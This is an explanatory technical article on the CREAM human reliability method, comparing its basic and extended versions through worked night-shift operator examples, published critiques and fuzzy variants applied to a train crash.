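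Near the border between two control modes, a small rating mistake can matter as much as a real change in the plant. Shirali and colleagues' table of levels swaps the effects of "appropriate" and "acceptable" procedures through a copying error, so it lists acceptable procedures as improving reliability. An analyst who used that table would give the night-shift operator one improved condition and a tactical mode, which would lower the highest failure probability from 0.5 to 0.1.

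### Different tasks, same interval

The calculation doesn't include the nature of the task, so the night-shift operator would receive the same interval for a much simpler job. Pressing a button to silence the alarm would still have a failure probability between 0.01 and 0.5, which is too high because most skilled actions fail less often than once in 100 attempts. In radiography, the basic version would give the same interval for switching on the equipment and spotting a faint crack if the conditions were the same. Larouzee and colleagues wanted a probability for interpreting a radiograph, so they used the extended version instead.

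In 2004, Hollnagel and Yushi Fujita took this reliance on context further. According to Ahn and Kurt, Hollnagel and Fujita calculated average failure rates from the conditions alone, without assumptions about individual actions.

The method also ignores which conditions are bad. Ahn and Kurt criticise a later, simplified version of CREAM for giving the same failure probability to different scenarios with equal numbers of good and bad influences, and this criticism also applies to the basic method. In the petrochemical plant, the head of control had too many goals and too little time, while the shift supervisor had poor procedures and inadequate training. Both had a very efficient crew, and the method assigned both to the tactical mode. Their jobs might go wrong in different ways and would need different remedies. An analyst can see this only by going back to the ratings.

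Bedford and Bayley explain that the basic method also treats different tasks as independent once the analyst has fixed the ratings. Misreading the first display doesn't change the calculated probability of misreading the second, although a wrong first impression could easily affect how the operator reads everything after it. The adjustment rules don't help, because they change the ratings of the conditions and do not connect the outcomes of tasks.

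According to Bedford and Bayley, Hollnagel presented the categories and probabilities only as plausible, and acknowledged that analysts would need other categories for workplaces unlike the kind he knew.

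## How does the extended method calculate a failure probability?

CREAM's extended method takes the nature of the task into account, so silencing an alarm and diagnosing its cause start from different probabilities. The analyst works through seven steps:

1. Split the task into small steps.
2. Give each step a cognitive activity, such as "observe" or "diagnose".
3. Look up which cognitive functions that activity uses. The four functions are observation, interpretation, planning and execution.
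4. Choose the most likely type of failure for each step.
5. Look up the nominal failure probability of that type, which is its probability before the analyst takes conditions into account.
6. Multiply it by a weight for each of the nine conditions.
7. Combine the results into a probability for the whole task.

For each step of the task, the extended method calculates the failure probability by multiplying the nominal probability by the nine weights.

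### From a task to its cognitive functions

Hollnagel recommends starting with a hierarchical task analysis, in which the analyst divides a goal into smaller goals and then into individual actions. If the plant does not exist yet, the analyst can work from design specifications.

The analyst then matches each action to one of 15 cognitive activities. The table shortens the definitions in *Human Reliability Analysis Methods Selection Guidance for NASA* (Chandler, Chang and colleagues, 2006). Its last column follows *Extended cognitive reliability and error analysis method for advanced control rooms* (Zhang, Yan and Liu, 2024).

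| Activity | Meaning | Functions |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinate | Bring systems into the arrangement a task needs | Planning, execution |
| Communicate | Pass on or receive information | Execution |
| Compare | Look for similarities or differences between measurements | Interpretation |
| Diagnose | Reason from signs or tests to the cause of a condition | Interpretation, planning |
| Evaluate | Assess a situation from the information at hand | Interpretation, planning |
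| Execute | Carry out a specified action, such as opening a valve | Execution |
| Identify | Establish the state of the plant or a component | Interpretation |
| Maintain | Keep the plant in a given state | Planning, execution |
| Monitor | Follow measurements over time | Observation, interpretation |
| Observe | Read particular measurements | Observation |
| Plan | Work out the actions that will achieve a goal | Planning |
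| Record | Write down events or measurements | Interpretation, execution |
| Regulate | Adjust a control to reach a target | Observation, execution |
| Scan | Review displays quickly for a general impression | Observation |
| Verify | Confirm a condition by inspection or test | Observation, interpretation |

Zhang and colleagues divide the cold startup of a nuclear plant into 19 steps. They classify checking the cooling water system as "evaluate", raising the control rods as "execute", and heating the primary loop as both "execute" and "monitor". After the eight initial checks, every step includes "execute", usually along with "verify" or "monitor".

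Some of the assignments are debatable. Communicating includes receiving a message, but the table allows only execution failures for it, so an analyst who wants to cover a misunderstood message has to add a separate step.

The night-shift operator's three steps are noticing the alarm (observe), checking related readings against each other (compare), and working out what has gone wrong (diagnose).

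### The 13 failure types

Each function has two to five generic failure types, and Hollnagel gives each type a nominal probability with lower and upper bounds. The table follows the copy in Xu, Shang and colleagues (2023), *An Improved CREAM Model Based on DS Evidence Theory and DEMATEL*, with the upper bounds of O2 and O3 corrected.

| Function | Failure type | Lower bound | Nominal | Upper bound |
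|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | O1 Wrong object observed | 0.0003 | 0.001 | 0.003 |
| | O2 Wrong identification | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| | O3 Observation not made | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| Interpretation | I1 Faulty diagnosis | 0.09 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| | I2 Decision error | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| | I3 Delayed interpretation | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Planning | P1 Priority error | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
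| | P2 Inadequate plan | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Execution | E1 Action of wrong type | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.009 |
| | E2 Action at wrong time | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.009 |
| | E3 Action on wrong object | 0.00005 | 0.0005 | 0.005 |
| | E4 Action out of sequence | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.009 |
| | E5 Missed action | 0.025 | 0.03 | 0.04 |

Copies of this table give different values for O2 and O3. Chandler and colleagues print a nominal value of 0.003 for both, 23 times lower than 0.07. Bedford and Bayley worked from the table in Hollnagel's book and report that the largest nominal value for observation is 70 times the smallest, which fits 0.07 and 0.001. Xu and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both give 0.07, but they print an upper bound of 0.017, which is below the lower bound of 0.02. The upper bound was probably meant to be 0.17.

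Serwy's *CREAM Navigator*, a program that guides analysts through CREAM's tables, had a similar error in the table for the ninth condition. Serwy corrected it in December 2011, more than four years after that version's release in 2007.

The bounds are the 5th and 95th percentiles. Bedford and Bayley point out that Hollnagel did not explain what the bounds represent. They could reflect conditions the analyst has not specified, or the limited precision of the method. Chandler and colleagues add that analysts have no guidance on how to change the bounds after applying the weights.

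Chandler and colleagues trace CREAM's numbers to expert judgement and four earlier works on human reliability analysis, including Swain's handbook. Hollnagel objected to giving actions a base failure rate, but his extended method takes its base rates largely from the tradition he was criticising. In 2012, he called "cognitive reliability" a misleading oversimplification and blamed the habits of risk assessment for the idea that processes such as interpretation have a reliability.

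Williams, who wrote another of the four works, also developed the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique (HEART), which British nuclear risk assessments adopted in the early 1990s. HEART gives a base probability of 0.16 for a complex task that requires a high level of comprehension and skill, close to CREAM's 0.2 for a faulty diagnosis. Because CREAM draws on Williams's work, the agreement is weak evidence for either number.

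### How the weights differ by function

The table omits only the condition levels that have a weight of 1 for every function.

| Condition | Level | Observation | Interpretation | Planning | Execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organisation | Very efficient | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| | Inefficient | 1 | 1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| | Deficient | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Working conditions | Advantageous | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 |
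| | Incompatible | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Interface | Supportive | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| | Inappropriate | 5 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Procedures | Appropriate | 0.8 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| | Inappropriate | 2 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Number of goals | More than capacity | 2 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Available time | Adequate | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| | Continuously inadequate | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Time of day | Night | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
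| Training | Adequate, high experience | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| | Inadequate | 2 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Crew collaboration | Very efficient | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| | Deficient | 2 | 2 | 2 | 5 |

The extended method treats a lasting shortage of time as far more harmful than night work, whereas the basic method counts all conditions equally. A condition's effect also depends on the function. A deficient organisation doubles the probability of planning and execution failures but does not affect observation or interpretation. All nine conditions affect execution, but organisation, interface and procedures do not affect interpretation.

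The extended method is hard to reconcile with the accident at Three Mile Island, where a misleading indicator light contributed to a wrong diagnosis. In this method, an inappropriate interface makes the operator five times as likely to misread the light but no more likely to misdiagnose the plant. Like the basic method, it also treats the steps as independent, so misreading the light would not make a wrong diagnosis more likely.

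Across all possible ratings, the combined weight for interpretation ranges from 0.1 to 240, a ratio of 2,400. For execution it ranges from 0.0512 to 4,800, a ratio of 93,750. Bedford and Bayley conclude that the nine conditions distinguish execution failures better than interpretation failures, and that CREAM needs further conditions for interpretation. This is awkward for CREAM because Hollnagel designed it for jobs that involve more thinking and less physical action.

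Xu and colleagues object that multiplying the weights can count the same influence more than once. An operator with too many goals and a lasting shortage of time gets a factor of 2 × 5 = 10 for interpretation, even if the extra goals cause the shortage.

The weights also change in jumps. Available time has a weight of 1 when temporarily inadequate and 5 when continuously inadequate, with no intermediate values. In HEART, the analyst rates how strongly each condition applies, on a scale from 0 to 1. A time shortage multiplies the base rate by 11 at full strength and by 6 at half strength.

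According to Bedford and Bayley, Hollnagel also described a simplified version in which the conditions select a control mode, and the mode determines how much to adjust the task's nominal probability. This version combines the two models.

### The night-shift diagnosis

The most likely failure for the operator's third step is a faulty diagnosis, with a nominal probability of 0.2. Diagnosis also uses planning, so the table includes both sets of weights.

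| Condition | Rating | Interpretation | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisation | Efficient | 1 | 1 |
| Working conditions | Compatible | 1 | 1 |
| Interface | Tolerable | 1 | 1 |
| Procedures | Acceptable | 1 | 1 |
| Number of goals | More than capacity | 2 | 5 |
| Available time | Temporarily inadequate | 1 | 1 |
| Time of day | Night | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Training | Adequate, limited experience | 1 | 1 |
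| Crew collaboration | Efficient | 1 | 1 |
| **Combined weight** | | **2.4** | **6** |

The probability of a faulty diagnosis is 0.2 × 2.4 = 0.48, which is near the top of the opportunistic interval that the basic method gives for the same operator.

The calculation also shows which changes would help. Reducing the number of goals to what the operator can handle would halve the probability to 0.24, and so would assigning a highly experienced operator. Moving the work to the day shift would lower it only to 0.4, while better displays or procedures would make no difference.

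### Combining the steps

The other two steps also need probabilities. If the likely failure in the first step is that the operator doesn't notice the alarm, the probability is 0.07 × 2.4 = 0.168. If the likely failure in comparing the readings is a decision error, the probability is 0.01 × 2.4 = 0.024.

Xu and colleagues take the largest step probability, 0.48, as the failure probability for the whole task. Bedford and Bayley instead describe combining the step probabilities according to how the task can fail. The operator has to get all three steps right, so if the steps are independent, the probability of failure is 1 − (0.832 × 0.976 × 0.52) = 0.58.

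The two rules differ more for longer tasks. Suppose a procedure has 19 steps, as many as the startup that Zhang and colleagues analysed, and each step has a failure probability of 0.03. The largest probability is still 0.03, but the probability that at least one step fails is 0.44.

Neither rule accounts for an operator noticing and correcting a mistake. Chandler and colleagues found no explicit treatment of recovery in CREAM, and no specific procedure for cases where one error makes another more likely.

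### Choosing the most likely failure type

The analyst chooses a failure type before applying the weights. Bedford and Bayley warn that a type that seems less likely at that point can end up with the highest probability, because the weights differ by function.

Suppose the night-shift operator's organisation is now deficient and the procedures are inappropriate. Neither change affects interpretation, but together they multiply the planning weight by 2 × 5 = 10. The table lists all the failure types available for the diagnosis step.

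| Failure type | Nominal | Original conditions | Worse organisation and procedures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty diagnosis | 0.2 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Decision error | 0.01 | 0.024 | 0.024 |
| Delayed interpretation | 0.01 | 0.024 | 0.024 |
| Priority error | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.6 |
| Inadequate plan | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.6 |

An analyst who chose faulty diagnosis as the failure type from the start would still report 0.48 and miss the two planning failures, which are now more likely. Calculating the probability of every available type before choosing one would avoid this mistake but require more arithmetic.

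In the original example, the choice of failure type also affects the result more than the conditions do. Choosing "delayed interpretation" instead of "faulty diagnosis" lowers the probability by a factor of 20, from 0.48 to 0.024, while all nine conditions together change it by a factor of only 2.4. Two analysts could agree on every rating and still report very different probabilities because one expected a slow diagnosis and the other a wrong one. Chandler and colleagues consider the division into activities highly reproducible but note that CREAM has no explicit procedure for identifying errors.

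### Products above 1

Because a faulty diagnosis has a nominal probability of 0.2, any combined weight above 5 gives a result above 1. If the night-shift operator becomes continuously short of time, the product rises from 0.48 to 2.4, and the analyst has to cut it to 1. If the operator's training is also inadequate, the product is 12, and the analyst again reports 1, even though the situation is worse.

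Bedford and Bayley calculated the probability of every failure type under every possible combination of ratings and found that nearly 10% of the results equaled 1. A single bad condition can be enough to produce this result. An operator on the day shift with a continuous shortage of time and otherwise neutral conditions has a faulty-diagnosis probability of 0.2 × 5 = 1, which taken literally means the operator would never diagnose an alarm correctly.

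Multiplying the odds of failure instead of the probability would keep every result below 1. A probability of 0.2 means odds of 1 to 4. A combined weight of 12 would turn these into odds of 3 to 1, or a probability of 0.75. For rare failures, the two calculations give almost the same answer.

*Quantitative Study on Human Error in Emergency Activities* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2022) averages the nine weights instead of multiplying them. It estimates error probabilities for 24 emergency activities, using reports on 54 road accidents in China that involved leaks of hazardous chemicals. For the initial handling of an accident, the average weight was 1.09, which raised the error probability from its nominal value of 0.03 to 0.0327.

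Averaging keeps the results below 1, but it removes most of the effect of the conditions. The night-shift operator's average weight for interpretation is 1.13, so the probability of a faulty diagnosis is 0.23 instead of 0.48. Even the worst rating on all nine conditions would raise it only to 0.45, which is less than multiplication gives for two bad conditions.

The 24 activities share only five probabilities, and four of the five are within about 10% of a nominal value in Hollnagel's table. The fifth, 0.77%, is about a tenth of what a nominal value of 0.07 would give, so it may come from another copying error. The ranking of the activities therefore depends mostly on which failure type Jiang and colleagues chose for each.

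## Do the two versions of CREAM agree with each other?

The extended method gives the night-shift operator a 0.48 probability of a faulty diagnosis, which is inside the basic method's interval of 0.01 to 0.5, so the two versions seem to agree on this type of failure. The basic method gives that interval for every kind of failure, but the extended method has a separate probability for each of its 13 failure types, so the table compares all 13. It applies the operator's combined weights (6 for planning, 2.4 for the other three functions) and compares the results with the intervals for both opportunistic and tactical control, because the operator is on the border between them.

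| Failure type | Extended method | Opportunistic interval (0.01 to 0.5) | Tactical interval (0.001 to 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty diagnosis | 0.48 | Inside | Above |
| Wrong identification; observation not made | 0.168 | Inside | Above |
| Missed action | 0.072 | Inside | Inside |
| Priority error; inadequate plan | 0.06 | Inside | Inside |
| Decision error; delayed interpretation | 0.024 | Inside | Inside |
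| Action of wrong type, at wrong time or out of sequence | 0.0072 | Below | Inside |
| Wrong object observed | 0.0024 | Below | Inside |
| Action on wrong object | 0.0012 | Below | Inside |

Eight of the 13 probabilities are inside the opportunistic interval. Ten are inside the tactical one, but the three outside it include the faulty diagnosis, the failure the analyst cares about most. A tactical rating would cap its probability at 0.1, while the extended method gives 0.48. In a screening method, an interval that is too low is more dangerous than one that is too high, because the analyst may drop the task from the detailed analysis rather than just do some unnecessary work.

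### All 31,104 combinations

Bedford and Bayley made the same comparison for every possible combination of ratings. They first worked out each combination's control mode. About 52% of the combinations are tactical, 37% opportunistic, 7% scrambled and 4% strategic. Strategic control takes up 17% of the area of Hollnagel's diagram, so the diagram makes it look about four times as common as it is.

The reason is that more of the levels reduce reliability than improve it. Two of the nine conditions can never improve reliability, and the organisation condition has two levels that reduce it but only one that improves it. If an analyst picked every rating at random, an average of 3.2 conditions would reduce reliability and 2.1 would improve it, before any adjustment. Conditions in real plants aren't random, so the percentages describe the method's categories and don't predict how often operators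 work in each mode.

Bedford and Bayley then tested agreement in two ways. The strict test required all 13 probabilities from the extended method to fall inside the interval for the control mode, and fewer than 1% of the combinations of ratings passed. The looser test calculated the share of the 13 that fell inside the interval and averaged it over all the combinations. The average was almost 70%, so the two versions conflict for about three in ten pairings of a failure type with a set of ratings.

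They also collected the probabilities that the extended method produces within each mode. The last column shows the range of the middle 90%.

| Control mode | Share of combinations | Basic method's interval | Middle 90% of extended results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic | 4% | 0.000005 to 0.01 | 0.0001 to 0.048 |
| Tactical | 52% | 0.001 to 0.1 | 0.00064 to 0.48 |
| Opportunistic | 37% | 0.01 to 0.5 | 0.0048 to 1 |
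| Scrambled | 7% | 0.1 to 1 | 0.029 to 1 |

In strategic control, every extended-method probability that misses the basic method's interval is above it. This is because the lowest probability the extended method can produce is 0.0000256, which is higher than the interval's lower bound. In scrambled control, every miss is below the interval, because the interval extends up to 1. The basic method is more optimistic than the extended method about the best conditions and more pessimistic about the worst.

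These figures come from an unfinished draft, which still has asterisks where a number should be. Its text gives geometric mean weights of 2.97 for interpretation and 5.58 for execution, but a table gives 1.61 and 2.11. Recalculating the means from Hollnagel's weights confirms the figures in the text. Converting base-10 logarithms back with the wrong base gives the table's figures. The finished article, *Screening, sensitivity, and uncertainty for the CREAM method of Human Reliability Analysis* (Bedford, Bayley and Revie, 2013), came out five years later and again concluded that the basic method's intervals are too narrow to be consistent with the extended method.

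### Why moving the borders would not help

Bedford and Bayley show that redrawing the diagram to move some combinations to a different mode can't repair the mismatch. The weights for observation multiply all three observation failures equally, so under any conditions the most likely failure is 70 times as likely as the least likely (0.07 against 0.001). The scrambled interval covers only a factor of 10 and the opportunistic interval a factor of 50, so neither can hold all three.

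Nor would it be enough for the analyst to name the cognitive function as well as the mode:

| Function | Lowest nominal probability | Highest nominal probability | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | 0.001 | 0.07 | 70 |
| Interpretation | 0.01 | 0.2 | 20 |
| Planning | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 |
| Execution | 0.0005 | 0.03 | 60 |

Only planning fits inside the scrambled interval, because its two failure types have the same nominal probability.

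The argument has one exception, which Bedford and Bayley don't discuss. If the combined weight for observation reaches 100, the least likely observation failure has a probability of 0.1. The other two come out at 7, which is impossible for a probability, so the analyst cuts them to 1, and all three fit the scrambled interval. An unsuitable interface, a lasting shortage of time, incompatible working conditions and too many goals are together enough to produce a weight of 100. Because this agreement depends on cutting impossible results, it does little to support the method.

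The strategic interval is also too low to include the probability of a faulty diagnosis, even though it covers a factor of 2,000. Under the best possible ratings, the combined weight for interpretation is 0.1, which reduces the nominal probability of a faulty diagnosis from 0.2 to 0.02. That is still above the interval's upper limit of 0.01.

Wu, Yan and colleagues (2017) make what sounds like the opposite complaint in *An Evidential Reasoning-Based CREAM to Human Reliability Analysis in Maritime Accident Process*. They consider the basic method's intervals too wide even for screening. Both complaints can be right, because an interval that has to cover every task from pressing a button to diagnosing a fault must be very wide, and then it tells the analyst little about any one of them.

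### How the weights follow the net score

The basic method uses little more than the net score. Bedford and Bayley asked how well this one number predicts the extended method's combined weight. They used the raw ratings, without the adjustment rules, and fitted a curve for each cognitive function:

log₁₀(weight) ≈ a × r² + b × r + c

Here r is the net score. For execution, a is 0.0065, b is −0.286 and c is 0.408. When bad conditions outnumber good ones by four, r is −4 and the sum is 0.104 + 1.144 + 0.408 = 1.656, so the weight is about 45. When good conditions outnumber bad ones by four, r is 4 and the sum is 0.104 − 1.144 + 0.408 = −0.632, so the weight is about 0.23.

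| Net score | Execution weight | Interpretation weight |
|---|---|---|
| +4 | 0.23 | 0.30 |
| +2 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| 0 | 2.6 | 1.7 |
| −2 | 10 | 4.5 |
| −4 | 45 | 13 |

Each point lost from the net score roughly doubles the probability of an execution failure and raises that of an interpretation failure by about 60%. The squared term is small, so the curve is nearly a straight line on a logarithmic scale, and the weight never jumps suddenly. In the basic method, the midpoint of the failure probability interval stays the same until the operator moves into a worse control mode, then rises by a factor of between 4.5 and 45.

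A net score of 0 gives a weight above 1 because bad conditions raise the weight more than good ones lower it. The largest single weight is 5 and the smallest is 0.5, so an equal number of good and bad conditions usually leaves the operator worse off.

The smooth curve describes averages, and individual cases can be far from it. An operator whose only problem is night work has a net score of −1 and an interpretation weight of 1.2. If the only problem is a lasting shortage of time, the net score is also −1 but the weight is 5. The curve gives a weight of 2.7 for both.

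The curve is also not evidence that people lose reliability smoothly. Multiplied weights add up on a logarithmic scale, so the average over thousands of combinations was likely to be close to a straight line. The extended method has no rule that lets several bad conditions together raise the failure probability by more than the product of Hollnagel's weights, so it can't represent a breaking point if real operators have one.

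Bedford and Bayley built a new screening method on this curve. The analyst identifies the cognitive function, takes the midpoint of its nominal probabilities and multiplies it by the weight from the curve. The analyst then puts an interval around the result, wide enough to hold 90% of the extended method's results. For the night-shift diagnosis, the midpoint is 0.045 and the weight is 4.5, which gives 0.2. The interval extends by a factor of about 15 in either direction, so it runs from 0.013 to 1, with the upper end capped at 1.

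For this operator the new interval is wider than the old one, which ran from 0.01 to 0.5. But the old intervals often miss the extended result, so Bedford and Bayley widened the basic method's intervals until they also held 90% of the extended results before comparing the two methods. A typical basic interval then spans a factor of about 390, compared with 175 for the new method. In this sense, the new method halves the uncertainty. A factor of 175 is still more than two powers of ten, and it measures only how well the screening method reproduces the extended one.

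### Which change matters more?

The two versions also differ in which changes in the conditions count as serious. The next table gives both methods' results for the three situations used earlier to show how the basic method's results change in steps.

| Situation | Net score | Basic method: mode and midpoint | Extended: faulty diagnosis | Extended: delayed interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crew is very efficient | −1 | Tactical, 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.012 |
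| Crew is efficient (the original example) | −2 | Opportunistic, 0.07 | 0.48 | 0.024 |
| Time also becomes continuously inadequate | −3 | Opportunistic, 0.07 | 1 (cut from 2.4) | 0.12 |

Only the change in the crew affects the basic method's result. In the extended method, that change doubles the failure probability, while the shortage of time raises it fivefold, or to 1 for a faulty diagnosis. For a faulty diagnosis, the two versions agree only in the middle row. The extended result is above the tactical interval in the first row and above the opportunistic interval in the last row.

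Suppose the plant's managers can afford one remedy for the situation in the last row. They could hire another operator to relieve the time pressure, or train the crew until it works together very efficiently. Either would bring the net score back to −2, so the basic method gives them little reason to prefer one over the other. In the extended method, relieving the time pressure cuts the probability of a delayed interpretation from 0.12 to 0.024, while training the crew cuts it only to 0.06.

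Bedford and Bayley conclude that the basic method is not really a simplification of the extended one, and that it would be better to treat them as two distinct models. Worse conditions do tend to raise the failure probability in both. Neither Hollnagel's intervals nor his weights are based on failure counts from operators working under these conditions, so we can't tell from the comparison which version describes people better.

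### Forms between the two methods

Unlike the extended method, the basic method ignores the task and lets the conditions act only through a control mode. Most of the conflict that Bedford and Bayley found comes from ignoring the task. The nominal probabilities of observation failures differ by a factor of 70, and they don't depend on the control mode. A mode-based model that gave each task its own base probability would avoid this conflict.

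Hollnagel's simplified version, in which the control mode supplies a single multiplier for the nominal probability, is a model of this kind. Suppose tactical control leaves the nominal probability unchanged and opportunistic control multiplies it by 5. When an operator moves from tactical to opportunistic control, the probability of a delayed interpretation rises from 0.01 to 0.05, and the probability of an action of the wrong type rises from 0.003 to 0.015. The harder task is still more likely to fail, and further decline within opportunistic control doesn't change either probability.

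Bedford and Bayley left this version out of their comparison, though it would have isolated the effect of the modes. Even with this version, some conflict with the extended method would remain. In the last two rows of the table above, the operator is in the same mode, but the combined weight for interpretation rises from 2.4 to 12.

Hollnagel later moved the other way and dropped the task. Fujita and Hollnagel (2004), in *Failures without errors*, argued that "human error" is ill-defined and that working conditions cause more adverse events than people do. They calculate a mean failure rate from the ratings alone, so the analyst gets one number instead of an interval and doesn't have to decide what counts as an error.

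A single rate is reasonable as an average over all the work an operator does under given conditions. But a plant risk assessment needs the probability that a crew fails at a particular step, such as switching the cooling system to recirculation, and the average could be far from the right value for that step. The factor of 70 between observation failures is as much a problem here as in the basic method.

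Much of the later work on CREAM has been shaped by researchers' wish for a single failure probability. In *Quantitative Analysis of Human Error Probability in High-Speed Railway Dispatching Tasks*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2020) report that many researchers stopped developing the extended method after Hollnagel disowned the idea of cognitive reliability in 2012, and worked on the basic method instead. The basic method gives only an interval, so these researchers needed a way to choose a point in it. According to Sun, Zhang and colleagues, He, Wang and colleagues (2008), in *A simplified CREAM prospective quantification process and its application*, calculated the probability from the context influence index, which is the net score with its sign reversed.

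Sun, Zhang and colleagues base their calculation on the assumption, which they call widely acknowledged, that the space of control modes is continuous. This removes the feature that made the basic method distinctive. If the failure probability rises a little with every point on a continuous scale, the four modes are only names for parts of that scale, and crossing from one to the next has no special effect.

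Sun, Li and colleagues (2012), in *Estimating Human Error Probability using a modified CREAM*, derived a similar point estimate from five assumptions and found it consistent with THERP and HEART. This consistency is weak support because CREAM's numbers come partly from the same sources.

A simplified formula keeps the nominal probability of the failure type and replaces the weights with a sum:

HEP = nominal probability × 10^(0.25 × sum of the indexes)

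Each condition has a performance influence index, which is positive if the condition makes failure more likely and negative if it makes it less likely. This is still a multiplier model, because an index of 1 multiplies the probability by 10^0.25, or about 1.8, and a sum of 4 multiplies it by 10. If every bad condition counted as +1 and every good one as −1, the formula would come close to Bedford and Bayley's curves, in which each point multiplies the probability by roughly 1.6 to 1.9. The night-shift operator would then have a sum of 2 and a faulty-diagnosis probability of 0.2 × 3.2 = 0.63, compared with 0.48 in the extended method.

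In practice the indexes vary in size. Guo and Suo (2024), in *Flight safety assessment based on a modified human error risk quantification approach*, applied the formula to a Boeing 737 crew approaching a runway in low visibility. Drawing on CREAM and discussions with experts, they set high experience at −1.8, for example, and incompatible working conditions at +1.6. They set temporarily inadequate time at +1, which nearly doubles the failure probability, although that condition has no effect in the extended method. The nine indexes add up to −2.4. The first step is to switch on the landing lights, and the likely failure is a missed action with a nominal probability of 0.03, so the adjusted probability is 0.03 × 10^(−0.6) = 0.0075.

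The same factor of 0.25 applies to all 26 steps of the approach, because each condition has the same index for every cognitive function. The 26 steps therefore have only four different probabilities, ranked in the same order as their nominal values. In the extended method, poor procedures and a deficient organisation can make a planning failure more likely than a faulty diagnosis. Under the simplified formula, no change in the conditions can alter which failure is most likely.

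## What do fuzzy and Bayesian versions change?

The simplified formulas give analysts one failure probability, but they drop the control modes or use them only as labels. Researchers who wanted to keep the modes had to address two defects in the basic method. One changed rating can move an operator into a different mode and raise the midpoint of the failure probability interval sevenfold. The interval is also too wide for an analyst who needs a single probability and learns only that it is between 0.01 and 0.5.

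Fuzzy versions of CREAM let a condition belong partly to two levels, such as "inadequate" and "adequate". Bayesian versions let the analyst assign a probability to each level. Both give weight to several control modes and combine them into one failure probability.

### How fuzzy CREAM works

Konstandinidou, Nivolianitou and colleagues (2006), in *A fuzzy modeling application of CREAM methodology for human reliability analysis*, built a pilot version for maintenance, field work and control-room operations in a chemical plant. They found the first results consistent with CREAM, and analysts can enter the numbers directly into a plant's risk assessment. Marseguerra, Zio and Librizzi, in *A Posteriori Human Reliability Analysis of a Train Crash Scenario*, extend this approach, which has five steps:

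1. Score each condition from 0 to 100, except time of day, which runs from 0 to 24.
2. Convert each score into a degree of membership, from 0 to 1, in each level. The levels overlap. Continuously inadequate time covers scores from 0 to 30 and temporarily inadequate time covers 20 to 80, so a score of 25 belongs partly to both.
3. Apply if-then rules. Each rule names one level for all nine conditions and gives the control mode that Hollnagel's diagram assigns to that combination.
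4. Give each rule a strength equal to the lowest of its nine memberships. If several rules lead to the same mode, keep the highest strength.
5. Convert the strengths of the modes into one failure probability.

Marseguerra and colleagues need 46,656 rules, more than the 31,104 combinations of ratings, because night appears twice on their 24-hour scale, before and after the day. The control mode depends only on how many conditions improve reliability and how many reduce it, so thousands of rules give the same result. *A new hybrid approach to human error probability quantification* repeats an earlier objection that many of the rules are redundant or contradict one another.

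The last step uses a curve for each mode over its interval of failure probabilities. *Development of FRAM Model Based on Structure of Complex Adaptive Systems* (Hirose and Sawaragi, 2019) describes a version that draws these curves on a logarithmic scale. The analyst can take the middle of the strongest mode's curve, or cut off each curve at its mode's strength and find the balance point of the combined shape.

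### An example with two conditions

Suppose only available time and training matter. The operator is in tactical mode if neither reduces reliability, opportunistic mode if one does, and scrambled mode if both do. Time scores 24 and training scores 23, and the categories for each overlap between 20 and 30. If membership changes linearly across the overlap, time has membership 0.6 in "continuously inadequate" and 0.4 in "temporarily inadequate". Training has membership 0.7 in "inadequate" and 0.3 in "adequate with limited experience".

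| Available time | Training | Strength of rule | Control mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuously inadequate (0.6) | Inadequate (0.7) | 0.6 | Scrambled |
| Continuously inadequate (0.6) | Limited experience (0.3) | 0.3 | Opportunistic |
| Temporarily inadequate (0.4) | Inadequate (0.7) | 0.4 | Opportunistic |
| Temporarily inadequate (0.4) | Limited experience (0.3) | 0.3 | Tactical |

The strengths are 0.6 for scrambled control, 0.4 for opportunistic and 0.3 for tactical. They can add up to more than 1 because they measure how well each mode fits, not how likely it is.

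Averaging the modes' logarithmic midpoints, weighted by each mode's strength, gives a simple approximation of the balance point. The next table compares this average with the strongest mode's midpoint when the time score rises slightly.

| Time score | Scrambled | Opportunistic | Tactical | Midpoint of strongest mode | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.32 | 0.090 |
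| 26 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.07 | 0.071 |

The weighted average falls by about a fifth. The midpoint of the strongest mode falls by a factor of 4.5, the same drop as in the basic method with a fixed border at 25. Fuzzy levels therefore remove the jump only if the analyst also averages across the modes in the last step.

The rule for strengths also discards information because it uses only the lowest membership, and Shirali and colleagues count this loss among the drawbacks of fuzzy CREAM. If training got worse and its membership in "inadequate" rose from 0.7 to 1, the strength of scrambled control would stay at 0.6, the lowest membership.

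### A train crash

Marseguerra and colleagues applied their version to a real accident, in which a commuter train hit a train waiting to enter a station. The commuter train had a system that sounds an alarm when the train passes a stop signal and brakes if the driver doesn't respond. The driver died, and investigators believe he had switched off the alarm by reflex.

The researchers rated six conditions as reducing reliability and three as neutral, so the basic method gives scrambled control and an interval from 0.1 to 1. The fuzzy version gives 0.316 from the strongest mode and 0.135 from the balance point, which also accounts for some opportunistic control. The researchers compare these with a central value of 0.55 for the basic method, which is the ordinary average of 0.1 and 1. But 0.316 is the midpoint of the same interval on a logarithmic scale, so the drop from 0.55 to 0.316 comes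 entirely from the change of scale.

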